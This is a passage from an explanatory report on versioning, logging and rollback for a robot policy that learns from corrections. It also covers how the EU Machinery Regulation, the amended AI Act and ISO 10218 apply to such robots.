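Neither approach works for rare and serious harm. To show that a robot injures someone in fewer than one attempt in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 attempts without an injury, which is about 2,500 hours of movement. It would have to start the count again after every update. Protection against injury therefore has to come mainly from parts that do not change with the policy, such as barriers and separate limits on speed and force.

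### Versions, rollback and logs

An approval check is of little use if nobody can tell which version passed it. A version includes the latent policy, the frozen model, the number of flow steps and the controller's limits. Before training Rho's latent policy, the software measures the typical range of the image and language features in the first expert episodes and uses these measurements to scale the policy's input. With the wrong frozen model or the wrong scaling, the latent policy would choose unsuitable noise.

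Saving Rho as a single checkpoint keeps matching parts together, but each saved version takes about 10 GB, assuming two bytes per parameter. The latent policy alone would take about 10 MB. A company could keep one copy of the frozen model and store a hundred versions of the latent policy in another 1 GB. It could also compute a hash of the frozen model, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, to prove that an update did not change the frozen weights.

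The small module makes updates easier to store, trace and undo, but it does not shorten the approval process, because a change to the module can still affect any task. An unchanged hash proves only that the large model's file is the same.

Rollback is simplest if the previous version stays on the robot's computer and the operator switches to it while the arms are still and the grippers are empty. But if the factory has fitted new grippers since the old version passed its approval tests, those results are only weak evidence of how it will perform now.

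A useful log records the version, camera images, starting noise, resulting movement, and every takeover with the operator's name. It also records each gate result and who approved the release. The same images, instruction and noise should produce nearly the same movement again, so an investigator could replay a mistake, then swap in the previous latent policy to see whether the update caused it.

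### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on machine safety. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, as Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) explains. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and show that it meets the regulation's safety requirements before they sell it or put it into service.

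Whether a later change requires a new assessment depends on whether it is a "substantial modification". A change, physical or digital, is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

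Most corrections would not come close to meeting these conditions, as some invented examples show.

| Change after installation | Did the manufacturer plan it? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns to hit the socket more often, at the same speed and in the same area | Yes | No |
| The same change, on a robot sold with a fixed policy | No | No, because the risk has not increased |
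| The robot learns to swing heavy castings past a walkway, and the factory must add a light barrier and reprogram the safety controls | No | Yes |
| The same change, which the manufacturer's original risk assessment covered | Yes | No |

The definition concerns physical safety, so an update that makes the robot pack the wrong part would not normally meet it, however much the error costs the customer.

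A manufacturer can therefore avoid repeated assessments by planning for learning from the start, but the first assessment then has to cover more. Under the safety requirements in Annex III, manufacturers must consider hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* points out that this applies particularly to the machine's movement space and tasks. CEMA represents makers of agricultural machinery, but the rule covers robots too.

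Under the same annex, such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules if that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. An operator with a SpaceMouse may therefore teach the robot a better way to hold a plug, but that training must not be able to raise the speed limit that protects people nearby.

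The "defined task" is hard to specify for a model that accepts any written instruction. If the manufacturer defines the task as inserting plugs, a robot that learns to pack toolboxes has gone beyond it. A broader definition, such as "handling objects under 2 kg on this table", lets the robot learn more within the defined task, but the manufacturer then has to assess the risks of every object the definition covers, including knives.

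The annex also requires the machine to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. A policy that only inserts plugs is probably not safety software, so the law may not require the fuller log that an investigator would want.

### When the learned policy protects people

The rules are much stricter if the learned part performs a safety function, meaning people rely on it to reduce a risk. An example is a network that stops the arm when it detects a hand. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among the products that need a third-party assessment. A similar rule covers machines with such systems built in.

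A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, carries out the assessment. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), it assesses only the built-in learning system, not the whole machine. Any type-examination certificate it issues lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must report changes that may affect the machine's conformity. These requirements would be hard to combine with weekly updates from corrections. Keeping the learned policy out of the safety functions is therefore legally simpler as well as safer.

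### Who counts as the manufacturer

The law places most duties on the manufacturer, which is whoever makes a machine and either sells it under its own name or puts it into service for its own use. A robot arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is only "partly completed machinery", so the manufacturer of the finished machine is often the integrator, the company that combines the arms, grippers, software and barriers into a working installation. If a factory builds its own installation, the factory is its manufacturer.

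Microsoft probably does not become a manufacturer by publishing Rho's weights. The regulation covers software as a product in its own right if it is a safety component, and Rho is not designed to be one. Offering the weights for free would not by itself exempt Microsoft, because supplying a product free in the course of business still counts as making it available on the market.

A factory that only corrects its robot within the planned limits remains a user. If its changes amount to a substantial modification, Article 18 makes the factory the manufacturer, and it must assess the changed machine. In either case, national workplace law applies to the factory as an employer.

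The research exemption covers only machines specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in laboratories. A university's custom-built robot could qualify, but a standard industrial arm in a factory pilot project would not.

### What remains unsettled

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover any policy that changes through machine learning after sale. A narrower reading would exclude Rho, because a person decides when to train it and installs each fixed checkpoint, as with any software update. The interpretation matters most if the learned part performs a safety function, because it could determine whether a notified body has to be involved.

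The European Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of that guide on 5 November 2026. None covers substantial modification, and the guide's editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

Advisers therefore have to offer their own guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reads the new rules as requiring anyone who modifies machinery to assess the risk. The definition of substantial modification is narrower, but a company can hardly know whether a change is substantial without some assessment. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry's association, also stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation. The German supplier item says on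 its blog that there are no official thresholds for reassessment under the regulation and suggests using the German labour ministry's paper on the old directive in the meantime.

For a robot that learns from corrections, the cautious approach is to write a short risk assessment for each new kind of task and keep it with the gate results. Repeating the assessment for every checkpoint would add little if the tasks, objects, speeds and workspace stay the same.

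### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules that fit learning robots more directly, at least for AI systems that it classes as high-risk:

- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** If a system keeps learning, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for its future operation.
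- **Changes planned in advance (Article 43).** A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as one.

FlowDAgger has this general kind of feedback loop, because unnoticed errors in successful runs can enter its training data. Article 15 would require the developer to address such effects if the system were high-risk.

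However, these articles will no longer apply directly to machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in that section. The Commission must instead add matching safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's main rules on high-risk AI in other products will now start to apply on that date too.

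From January 2027, a learning robot in Europe will fall under the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour. The more detailed requirements from the AI Act will apply later.

KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the move in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. The amending law justifies the move on the grounds that two overlapping sets of rules would burden manufacturers, and it requires the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

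The new requirements may still differ from the old ones in ways that affect corrections. The Commission has to carry over the technical requirements, including human oversight and feedback loops, as well as the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It does not have to carry over Article 43, so whether a planned change needs a new assessment will depend on the Machinery Regulation's definition, which does not itself require the manufacturer to have documented the change in advance.

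The AI Act also defines a substantial modification more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. It includes unplanned changes to a system's intended purpose, even if the machine needs no new guards. A high-risk robot that learned a new job could have needed a new assessment under the AI Act, but may not need one under the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission addresses this, manufacturers will have more freedom to change such robots after installation.

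### Would Rho be high-risk?

An ordinary plug-inserting policy would probably not be high-risk. AI in a product falls into that class only if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A robot whose learned policy performs no safety function normally doesn't need such an assessment.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. Under the amended AI Act, a component qualifies if its failure endangers people or property, even if nobody designed it for safety. A policy that controls a strong robot arm could therefore qualify. But an introductory passage in the amending law excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience. The Machinery Regulation covers only components that have a safety function and are placed on the market separately.

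If a high-risk robot does fall under the new rules, its manufacturer will have the main responsibility. Article 25 of the AI Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if the company substantially modifies that system. That article is not on the Commission's list either, so the Machinery Regulation will determine who is responsible for a modified robot.

Some guidance is already out of date. The notified bodies' May 2026 collection still includes a sheet based on Article 43 of the AI Act, under which these bodies must be able to check a machine's AI against the Act's requirements. They will need a new basis for those checks once the Commission has written the machinery version of those requirements.

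### ISO 10218 and its American counterpart

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators. ISO revised both parts in 2025, and ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 adopts them as the American standard. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Part 2 treats the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles and its task as one application. An arm that is safe with a sponge can be dangerous with a knife, so the integrator has to assess the risks of the whole application. A correction that only improves the angle of a plug should leave that assessment valid. But if the robot learns to carry sharper or heavier objects, or to work closer to people, someone needs to review the assessment, even if the hardware has not changed.

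The robot maker is responsible for the arm and its built-in safety functions, and the integrator is responsible for the application. A company that only publishes a model does not fit neatly into either role. A factory that downloads Rho, fine-tunes it and installs it on its own robots is in effect its own integrator. If it then hires an outside firm to collect corrections, the contract should specify who reviews the risk assessment and who approves each new version.

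In Europe, a manufacturer that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026) show that in April the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the new regulation. Until machinery standards are ready, the July amendments let manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act for the future requirements on high-risk AI.

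The United States has no equivalent of the EU's rules on substantial modification for factory robots. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, including every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. An American factory would therefore not need official approval for each corrected checkpoint. As the employer, it would still be responsible for an update that made the robot dangerous, and R15.06 would be an obvious standard for judging whether it had taken reasonable care.
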